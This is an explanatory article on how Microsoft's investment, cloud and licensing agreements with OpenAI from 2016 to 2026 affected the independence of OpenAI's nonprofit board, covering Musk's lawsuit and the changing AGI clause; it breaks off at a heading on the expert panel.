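# How Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI limited the nonprofit's independence

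## OpenAI's nonprofit and its agreements with Microsoft since 2019

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and a nonprofit still formally controls it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and immediately became its dominant investor. Over the next seven years, the two companies signed agreements about who would supply OpenAI's computers, who could sell its technology, how they would share the income, and what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that does most paid work better than people do. The nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Its board might one day want to slow the work down or take it in a direction that costs investors money, and people disagree about how free the agreements with Microsoft left it to do so.

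OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and a for-profit company beneath it that takes investors' money. From 2019 the for-profit was a partnership that limited what investors could earn. In October 2025 it became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares and must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the company when that change closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. A 26 percent stake would not normally give control of a company, but the nonprofit also has special rights to appoint every director of the for-profit and replace them at any time, so the question is whether the nonprofit's board is independent.

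### Why a nonprofit needed billions

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. The founders promised to encourage publication and to share any patents with the world. A group of donors, including Musk, Altman and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business), committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, slightly misdescribed this as technology giants banding together to invest $1 billion. Most of the named donors were individuals, and a donor, unlike an investor, has no claim on what the money produces.

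The nonprofit set out its commitments in the OpenAI Charter, a short document that *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) dates to April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declares that its primary fiduciary duty, the obligation to put someone else's interests before its own, is to humanity.

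The Charter also promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. OpenAI can keep that promise only if it is free to stop its own work and help a rival, and that freedom is hard to retain once somebody else has paid for the work.

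The definition of AGI is easy to understand but hard to apply, because it includes no list of jobs or test and doesn't name anyone to decide when systems have met it. This did little harm in a statement of aims but became awkward once money depended on the definition. As Willison points out, a contract that depends on whether AGI has arrived needs something more concrete. OpenAI also described AGI inconsistently. In July 2019, it described AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person, which is a standard of knowledge and not of the value of work (OpenAI, 2019). In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

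In March 2019 OpenAI explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would now need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). It saw no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission, so it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" partnership. Investors and employees joined as limited partners, who contribute money or work and share in the profits. The nonprofit controlled the partnership as its general partner. Each investor negotiated a profit cap in advance, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion.

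The nonprofit built several protections into the structure. Every investor and employee signed paperwork that began with a large purple box stating that the partnership's duty to the Charter came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. These protections were strong on paper, but they dealt with what investors could expect as investors. Other contracts would determine what a supplier of computers or a holder of a technology licence could insist on. Four months later, Microsoft became an investor, supplier and commercial partner at the same time.

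### What Microsoft wanted besides a return

Microsoft had strategic as well as financial reasons to invest in OpenAI. At one time or another, it wanted to gain a large customer, get technology for its products, and keep a promising partner away from a competitor. Its negotiations with OpenAI are unusually well documented because Musk later sued both companies. The technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 documents, many of them newly public from that lawsuit.

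Within hours of OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team to ask whether anyone had called Microsoft, and remarked that Amazon seemed to have sneaked in. OpenAI was then running its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated what he described to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. He cited Amazon's terms, especially the marketing commitments it wanted, as a reason for leaving. An internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 listed the benefits to Microsoft: a well-known customer taken from Amazon, a reputation for leadership in AI, and a new audience of developers for Azure, its cloud service. In November, *OpenAI and Microsoft* (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, 2016) announced that Azure would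 become OpenAI's primary cloud platform. Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016) presented the deal as a shared ambition.

Publicity was not enough to persuade Microsoft to give OpenAI much more computing power. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers, far more than Microsoft already supplied, so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives calculated the cost and refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 Microsoft's managers were struggling to find anyone in the company willing to sponsor a bigger deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in an email that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable AI chips. He also worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage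 Microsoft. Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an AGI breakthrough.

A year later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Google's lead in AI was a major reason. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become very worried after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own, according to Nadella's testimony, but Nadella and Scott had come to think OpenAI's work on large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) was more promising than the alternatives. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

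CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish account of Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026, puts Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion, including both Azure sales and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's own revenue. It puts the money Microsoft had paid in since 2019 at $11.9 billion. Revenue is not profit, and Microsoft's stake has since become worth about $135 billion, so the return on its investment mattered too. Still, Microsoft was earning large sums from OpenAI's activity, and a reduction in that activity would have hurt those earnings.

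OpenAI had its own reason to prefer such a partner. Its co-founder Brockman wrote in the July 2019 announcement that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but that doing so would change OpenAI's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI" technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had the option but not the obligation to license any given technology. Fortune also observed that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. The nonprofit's leaders thus saw licensing as a way to protect the research from the commercial pressure of building a product, which complicates the argument that the Microsoft deal created that pressure.

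### How the terms became public

None of the main agreements appears to be public in full. Outsiders know about them only from company announcements, Microsoft's financial filings, the lawsuit, and news reports that cite unnamed sources.

The companies' announcements are the safest evidence for what they state, because Microsoft is a listed company and could get into legal trouble for misdescribing a deal of this size. However, they leave out details. When the companies extended their partnership in January 2023, Microsoft (2023) described a "multibillion dollar" investment and OpenAI (2023) a "multi-billion dollar" one, but neither gave a figure. Both also mentioned in passing a 2021 investment that, according to GeekWire, neither had previously disclosed.

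Microsoft and OpenAI have also described one deal differently. In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. OpenAI (2020) omitted "exclusively" and stressed that outside developers would continue to use GPT-3 through its API, the service that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Both accounts can be true if the exclusivity covered something narrower than use of the model, but the headlines alone don't show what it covered.

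Evidence from Musk's lawsuit adds details that the announcements leave out. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft of helping them. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he told the jury "it's not OK to steal a charity". GeekWire cautions that the exhibits it drew on are a partial record, selected to support his case, and redactions hide some of the names and sums. Readers cannot tell how many emails pointing the other way were left out, so remarks that show a mood or a motive deserve more caution than documents that set out a contract term.

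An OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter later testified under oath that those rights covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Musk's side selected the memo as evidence, but that matters much less because Wetter's testimony agrees with it.

The court has not ruled on who was right about the nonprofit. Nadella, Altman, Brockman and Musk all testified in a three-week trial in the spring of 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach of the charity's obligations, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it two days later. Fortune (2026) quotes Microsoft welcoming the dismissal of the claims as "untimely". A second phase is still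 open. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, it concerns competition law, including Microsoft's exclusive licence and exclusive supply of computing, and the judge has also appointed a mediator. This phase may make more of the contracts public.

Press reports based on unnamed sources or unpublished papers are the weakest of the four, though they still have some value. In the best-known example, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement tied AGI to a system's ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Its reporters cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which are better evidence than hearsay. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the wording. In a February 2026 joint statement, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but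 they did not say what it was.

### The agreements from 2016 to 2026

The public record contains eight main agreements. The first came before Microsoft's investment and involved no equity. Microsoft (2025) gives the fullest account of the January 2025 agreement, and OpenAI (2025) gives the fullest account of the October 2025 one. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published matching texts about the April 2026 agreement.

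| Date | Sum Microsoft invested | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | None; Altman had negotiated about $50 million of donated computing | Azure became OpenAI's primary cloud platform | Announcements by Brockman and colleagues and Microsoft; the sum from an email quoted by GeekWire |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | Microsoft became exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology | Announcement by OpenAI; the option from GeekWire |
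| September 2020 | None announced | Microsoft received a licence to use GPT-3 in its own products | Announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | More funding, undisclosed at the time | GeekWire, from court filings |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft would use OpenAI's models across its products; Azure remained exclusive for all OpenAI's computing | Announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI; the sum from GeekWire |
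| January 2025 | None announced | For new computing capacity, a right of first refusal replaced exclusivity: Microsoft could offer to supply it before others did | Announcement by Microsoft |
| October 2025 | None announced; existing stake valued at about $135 billion | The for-profit became a public benefit corporation; Microsoft's licences to models and products now ran through 2032; the right of first refusal ended | Announcement by OpenAI |
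| April 2026 | None announced | Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive; OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud | Announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft |

Only the first $1 billion was public when Microsoft committed it. The three investments add up to $13 billion, which matches the "total funding commitments" Microsoft later gave in a quarterly filing, as GeekWire reported. GeekWire added that Microsoft had reportedly put another $750 million into a funding round just after that quarter ended. Microsoft paid the money gradually, and a later filing, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, shows $11.6 billion paid by 30 September 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, the largest sum in any of these agreements.

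### Five acts that test independence

The nonprofit could make some major decisions independently of Microsoft but not others. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and in November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Two years later, the nonprofit could not complete the restructuring of the for-profit without the company's approval.

It is more useful to ask, for each specific action an independent board might want to take, whether an agreement prohibited it, gave Microsoft a say in it, or made it expensive. Five such actions cover most of what the Charter could require.

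1. Train less, or pause training. The promise to stop competing with a safer project comes to this in practice. Microsoft would sell less computing and wait longer for new models.
2. Withhold a model. The board might judge a system too dangerous to release, as OpenAI's staff once feared about GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. Keeping a model from the public is also a different matter from keeping it from a company that holds a licence to it.
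3. Change supplier or partner. The nonprofit did this without much trouble in 2016, when it moved from Amazon to Microsoft, and again when it took the Dota 2 project to Google. Helping a rival project, as the Charter envisages, might require it on a much larger scale.
4. Replace the leadership. Control of the for-profit means little if the board cannot remove its chief executive and make the removal stick. Altman was back within a week.
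5. Change the legal structure. The nonprofit created the capped-profit partnership in March 2019, before Microsoft had any stake in it. Any later board that wanted to restructure the for-profit, merge it with another project or wind it up had Microsoft's approval rights to deal with.

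## Three views of what the agreements did to the nonprofit's independence

Musk, Microsoft and OpenAI accept the outline of the agreements but disagree about how much power Microsoft's rights gave it over the nonprofit. Musk thinks the agreements put the nonprofit under Microsoft's influence. Microsoft and OpenAI think they let the nonprofit raise money without handing over control. A third view is that the choice of partner mattered little, because a charity that wants to build some of the most expensive machines in the world will depend on whoever pays for them.

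Nearly everyone who has argued this at length had something to gain. Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI later rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Nadella was defending Microsoft in court. So it makes sense to assess the premises separately from the people who hold them. The judge in Musk's lawsuit treated several of those premises as undisputed facts.

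### The case that Microsoft captured the nonprofit

In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk wrote that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". In the same month he made his last payment to OpenAI, towards its office rent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the remark in her ruling of January 2026, which FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces. Musk gave no argument for it at the time, but the facts in the ruling are enough to build one:

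1. The nonprofit kept the right to control a company but gave up the means to do anything itself. After creating the for-profit in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it.
2. The for-profit relied on Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider, for its computers.
3. The nonprofit made promises to Microsoft directly. Together with the for-profit, it signed the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement of 2019. That agreement also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make the model open source, meaning free for anyone to use and adapt.

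If all this is right, the board could vote as it liked, but a vote to publish, slow down or leave might conflict with Microsoft's contract rights, and the board had no staff or computers of its own to fall back on.

Good evidence supports the claim that the nonprofit was nearly empty. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. But OpenAI moved the staff and technology out itself, and the judge did not link that transfer to any request from Microsoft. The open-source restriction is better evidence against Microsoft, though it covered only one model for one year. The founders had set up the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and the nonprofit signed away that option for a commercial partner.

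Some Microsoft executives were uneasy early on. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its people could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020, a few weeks after Musk's remark, executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The ruling's quotation ends there, and the judge added that the missing word was "presumably" OpenAI. The notes are evidence that the executives were uneasy, but they don't describe a contract term.

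The most awkward document for OpenAI dates from February 2022, when Altman shared with Microsoft his plans to restructure the company. One aim was to "[r]emove Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". American tax law restricts how far a charity may benefit private parties. Microsoft therefore knew that OpenAI's chief executive wanted to end the nonprofit's control. But as far as the ruling shows, the idea was Altman's, not Microsoft's. The nonprofit was still formally in control when the restructuring happened in 2025.

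Like Musk, a group of ChatGPT users took Microsoft to court over these terms. They claimed that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The users' claim that Microsoft's terms hurt OpenAI itself is closer to the question of whether the agreements took choices away from OpenAI than Musk's claim that Microsoft and OpenAI's leaders profited together at the charity's expense.

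### The case that the terms protected it

The opposite argument starts from OpenAI's other ways of raising money. It could have built a product, which Brockman said in 2019 would change its focus, or sold control. In early 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI instead licensed its technology, and by its own announcement only the pre-AGI part. The deal therefore excluded the technology that the nonprofit most needed to control.

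Nadella told the jury that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control over the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Waters (2026) in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*. On this account, Microsoft was a customer and investor with a good contract, and it could not appoint or remove the nonprofit's directors. Nadella objected to two possible directors during the crisis of November 2023, but he said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

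He also argued that Microsoft took a risk nobody else would take. In testimony reported by GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door". He said Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, and the return could just as easily have been zero. He added that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". OpenAI made a similar claim in a January 2026 statement to Bloomberg Government, calling the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever".

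The testimony about risk explains why Microsoft deserved a large return better than it shows that the nonprofit stayed independent. Someone who takes a big risk usually wants more say over what happens next, and Nadella described something similar. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted to be sure of access to the technology that came out of the partnership. The claim that nobody else would fund OpenAI also needs qualifying. The for-profit had already raised a first round from other investors in March 2019, before Microsoft arrived, although the ruling records no rival offer anywhere near $1 billion.

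The nonprofit's wealth is even weaker evidence of its independence. Wealth lets the nonprofit do more good through grants, but much of it is in shares of the for-profit, so the board would reduce the value of the charity's own assets if it slowed the for-profit down.

Licensing also didn't keep OpenAI away from products for long. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion two months later. The benefit Brockman described in 2019 therefore lasted a little over three years, though this doesn't prove that Microsoft pushed OpenAI into products. The argument now rests on Microsoft having no vote on the nonprofit's board and on the deal withholding AGI from Microsoft. How much withholding AGI was worth depends on the AGI clause, the terms under which a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights.

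### The case that money was the real limit

Lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft have argued that the mission required this kind of funding. William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that some charitable missions need "resources that donations alone simply cannot supply", and that AI is a textbook example. His colleague Sarah Eddy said OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without for-profit partnerships. Russell Cohen, for Microsoft, said Musk's departure left OpenAI "in need of massive amounts of compute and capital". The founders had worried about this need as early as 2017. Musk, one of the largest donors, gave about $38 million over five years, and Microsoft's first investment was about 26 times as large.

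None of these lawyers argued that any large funder would have asked for the same terms as Microsoft, and they had little reason to, because their clients say the terms were good. That claim is an inference from the record, and Musk's proposal is the best evidence for it. As a possible funder, he wanted much more than Microsoft got, and his proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control. Amazon is a smaller example, since its discounted computing in 2016 came with marketing commitments that Altman disliked.

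Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI also explains some of its demands. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Any company that depended on a partner for its most important technology would probably have wanted a right to keep using it.

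Most large investors would ask for a limit on profits high enough to attract money, or a say over mergers. But only a big technology company would want exclusive cloud supply or a licence to put OpenAI's models into office software. A pension fund, or a rich individual without a cloud business, would have no use for either. In 2019 OpenAI needed computers as well as cash, so the companies best placed to help were also the most likely to ask for exclusivity. It is therefore plausible that any funder able to meet OpenAI's needs would have asked for similar terms, but this doesn't show that every large funder would have.

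A deeper objection is that OpenAI needed billions because it had decided to build the largest systems itself. Its Charter even describes circumstances in which it would stop doing so and help another project instead. A nonprofit that did safety research, or published work on a smaller scale, might have survived on donations. OpenAI's leaders would answer that such an organisation would have had little influence over how AGI turned out, and they may be right. But that was a judgement about strategy, and the board could have decided differently before it signed anything.

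The founders' ambitions are another possible explanation. In November 2017, twenty months before Microsoft invested, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". OPB reported that he revealed at the trial that his stake is now worth about $30 billion. Musk's side used the notes because they help his case. The notes also contain doubts, including the thought that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Still, they make it hard to argue that OpenAI moved towards profit only because of Microsoft or the price of computers.

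If money was the main limit, loosening Microsoft's terms should not have made the nonprofit much freer. Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity between January 2025 and April 2026. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and moving towards a share offering that OPB described as potentially one of the largest in history. Public shareholders would have no licence to OpenAI's models, but they would care a great deal about its growth.

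### What the court decided

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. His main claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted a breach of the duties that OpenAI and its leaders owed to donors. Under California law, a defendant is liable on such a claim only if it knew that someone else's conduct was a breach of duty and gave that person substantial help or encouragement. Suspicion isn't enough, though circumstantial evidence can prove knowledge.

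In January 2026 the judge threw out two other claims against Microsoft but sent the aiding claim to trial. One of the dismissed claims depended on a contract claim that Musk had dropped, and for the other he had no evidence that Microsoft had received any benefit directly from him. Microsoft's only argument against the aiding claim was that it lacked knowledge. It said that nobody had told it of any conditions on Musk's gifts, and that OpenAI had stated in each investment agreement that it was not breaking any obligation to a third party. The judge replied that this conflicted with Musk's evidence but did not disprove it, and pointed to Scott's email, the 2020 meeting notes and the 2022 plan to take the nonprofit out of control. She found "considerable evidence raising a triable issue of fact" (FindLaw). At that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting dismissal,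 so the ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably side with Musk.

Even a full verdict would have settled only part of the question about the nonprofit's independence. Musk said he gave money on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Neither condition required that the board be free to pause training or withhold a model. OpenAI could have formally remained a nonprofit while Microsoft controlled its board, and an independent board could have broken both conditions. According to Waters, the judge also warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a broad trial about the dangers of AI.

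At trial, Microsoft's lawyers asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the GPT-3 licence or the $10 billion deal of 2023. He said no each time, though the two men had each other's phone numbers. Cohen ended his closing speech by telling the jury to "just remember the tweet", meaning Musk's remark that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The tweet is the best-known statement of the capture argument, but Cohen used it as evidence that Musk had sued too late. Musk posted it almost a year before August 2021, the cut-off for the charitable trust claim.

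The jury reached its verdict on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours. On the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether each claim was filed too late and, if it was, skip the remaining questions on that claim. They found that both the trust claim and the claim that OpenAI's leaders had unjustly enriched themselves were late. According to Law360, they also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. The Decoder (2026) reported that the judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict. Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026), confirmed that the claim against Microsoft failed along with the others.

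Both sides have since claimed more than the jury found. Eddy told The American Lawyer that the evidence showed Musk's claims to be both late and without merit, "and the jury agreed", but the jury found only that they were late. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No court has found that they did. The law professor Shubha Ghosh said "We haven't reached those substantive issues yet" and was not sure that anyone ever would, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

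Musk has announced an appeal, but he had not filed one when Mondaq reviewed the case, some time after 10 August 2026. He can't normally appeal until the whole case is over, and the competition claims are still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. OpenAI opposed this, and the judge had not granted it by the time of that review. The appeal that xAI brought in the summer of 2026 is in a different lawsuit, about alleged theft of data-centre trade secrets.

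The pending competition claims by Musk and xAI challenge Microsoft's exclusive terms and the limits on OpenAI's investors backing rivals. In June the judge doubted whether these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she wanted fuller arguments before deciding. Her mediator, the retired federal judge R. David Proctor, is to seek a "just, speedy and inexpensive resolution", according to her order as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If mediation fails, he will help her manage the competition claims. A ruling on those claims would concern the effect on rivals such as xAI, and an exclusive supply contract can be lawful in a competitive market even if it leaves a charity unable to change supplier.

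### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the nonprofit with different things. Musk compares it with the open, donor-funded laboratory he says he paid for, and concludes that the nonprofit lost almost everything. Nadella compares it with a laboratory that had run out of money, and concludes that the nonprofit gained enormously. Someone who thinks capital was the real limit compares it with the same nonprofit under another large backer, and sees little difference. People who agree on every clause of the agreements can therefore still disagree about their effect. The comparison with another backer is the most useful for judging whether Microsoft's terms in particular limited the board, but it is also the hardest to check, because we know of no other company that made OpenAI a comparable offer.

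The views also differ on whether a power counts toward independence if using it would be ruinous. Nadella's distinction between rights to technology and control of the company accurately describes who could vote, but it would matter much less if the board could not act without losing its computers, its staff or its investors' money. Altman's dismissal and the later restructuring of the for-profit are the best tests of whether the board could.

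Some terms may have gone beyond what OpenAI had to accept to raise the money. Microsoft's expected return, which its executives put at $92 billion in 2023, may have been ordinary for such a risky investment. Exclusive cloud supply, the technology licence and the approval rights need a separate justification, because each could block or delay a different decision by the board.

Lastly, the three views differ on how much the AGI clause protected the nonprofit. If the board could use the clause in practice, it may have had a way to end Microsoft's rights when it mattered most. Without the clause, the argument that the terms protected the nonprofit rests mostly on Microsoft's lack of a board seat.

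## Could the nonprofit board end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI?

The answer changed with each version of the AGI clause. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could apparently decide by itself that OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. In 2023 the companies added a profit test, which may have given Microsoft a veto. From October 2025 a panel of outside experts had to confirm any declaration, and since April 2026 a declaration has had no known effect on Microsoft's rights. No known version required OpenAI to stop or slow its training, which is the main problem with calling the clause a safety brake.

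### What the 2019 agreement kept from Microsoft

In 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. It later explained on its website that the board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

On OpenAI's own wording of the clause, Microsoft would have lost its rights only to the system that counted as AGI and, presumably, to whatever came after it. It would have kept its rights to every earlier model, including those it was building into its products, and the board had no way of taking these back. Many descriptions of the clause are broader. Willison, for example, writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology null and void.

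These agreements have mostly been kept secret, but the 2019 contract became an exhibit in Musk's trial in early May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for the technology site The Verge, reported that it runs to 36 pages and repeats the Charter's definition of AGI, except that it refers to one "system" where the Charter has "systems". The lawyers may have preferred the singular because a contract that excludes something from a licence has to identify it, but they did not make the test any more precise. Lopatto and Field's short report does not cover which of Microsoft's rights would end or how the companies would settle a dispute.

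Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that Microsoft probably gave little away by agreeing to this in 2019. A company that thought AGI was decades away could sign such a clause and still sell cloud computing, and Microsoft's head of AI research had seen no sign of a breakthrough. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet for the for-profit, in which OpenAI warned other investors that they might not know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

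To use this power well, the board also needed to know what OpenAI was building. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI's six-member board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Yet two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to deposition testimony that GeekWire reported. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". ChatGPT was a new way of using existing technology and nobody thought it was AGI, but directors who missed its release might also have been late to hear about a system that met the definition.

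### The profit test added in 2023

The 2023 agreement is the hardest version to reconstruct because its text is not public and the reports about it conflict. It added a test called "sufficient AGI," which The Information, drawing on OpenAI's investor documents, reported as about $100 billion in profits. Summaries of that report differ. In the passage Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits, while The Decoder described systems that need to generate them. The difference is large because OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Under the wording Willison quotes, the board could argue that OpenAI's systems met the test years before the company earned the profits.

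Two accounts that WIRED published in 2025 disagree about how the newer "sufficient AGI" test fitted with the Charter's definition of AGI. In one, there were two separate routes. The board could declare AGI under the Charter's definition on its own authority, and Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology. Or OpenAI could claim that it had reached sufficient AGI, but Microsoft had to approve the claim. In the other account, OpenAI had to pass both tests before it could deny Microsoft anything. The board would decide whether a system met the Charter's definition, and Microsoft could challenge that decision only by suing. The board would also have to find that the system was sufficient AGI, and Microsoft had to agree, though it could not object unreasonably. A court might have made the final decision on either point.

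If the routes were separate, the board kept the power it had in 2019, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion without removing that power. But OpenAI would then have had little use for a harder test that needed Microsoft's approval, because it already had an easier one that did not. The harder test would make sense only if meeting it ended more of Microsoft's rights, or ended them in a way that was harder to challenge, and no report describes such a difference.

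If both tests applied, the board lost its unilateral power in 2023. It could still refuse to declare AGI, but a declaration would take effect only with Microsoft's agreement or a judge's ruling. Microsoft is more likely to have accepted those terms, since it was about to make its largest investment in OpenAI. The Information also supports this reading, reporting that AGI would be achieved "only when" systems could generate the profits. But in July 2024 Fortune was still quoting OpenAI's simpler description, in which the board decides and there is no profit test. A company is more likely to leave out a complication on its website than in a document it gives to investors, so the stricter reading seems more probable, but not by a wide margin.

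A third account would make the disagreement between the other two less important. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the 2023 agreement already included that term, declaring AGI before 2030 might have ended some payments or exclusive rights, but not Microsoft's access. But the companies were renegotiating in late 2024, so this might instead have been a term under discussion. It resembles the deal they announced ten months later.

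The text of the 2023 agreement would settle most of this, including whether the two tests were alternatives, when Microsoft's licence ended, and whether disputes went to a court or a private arbitrator. The Verge's list of trial exhibits released by 1 May 2026 does not include the agreement. If the competition phase of Musk's case goes ahead, lawyers could also question the agreement's negotiators under oath about what they meant.

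### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

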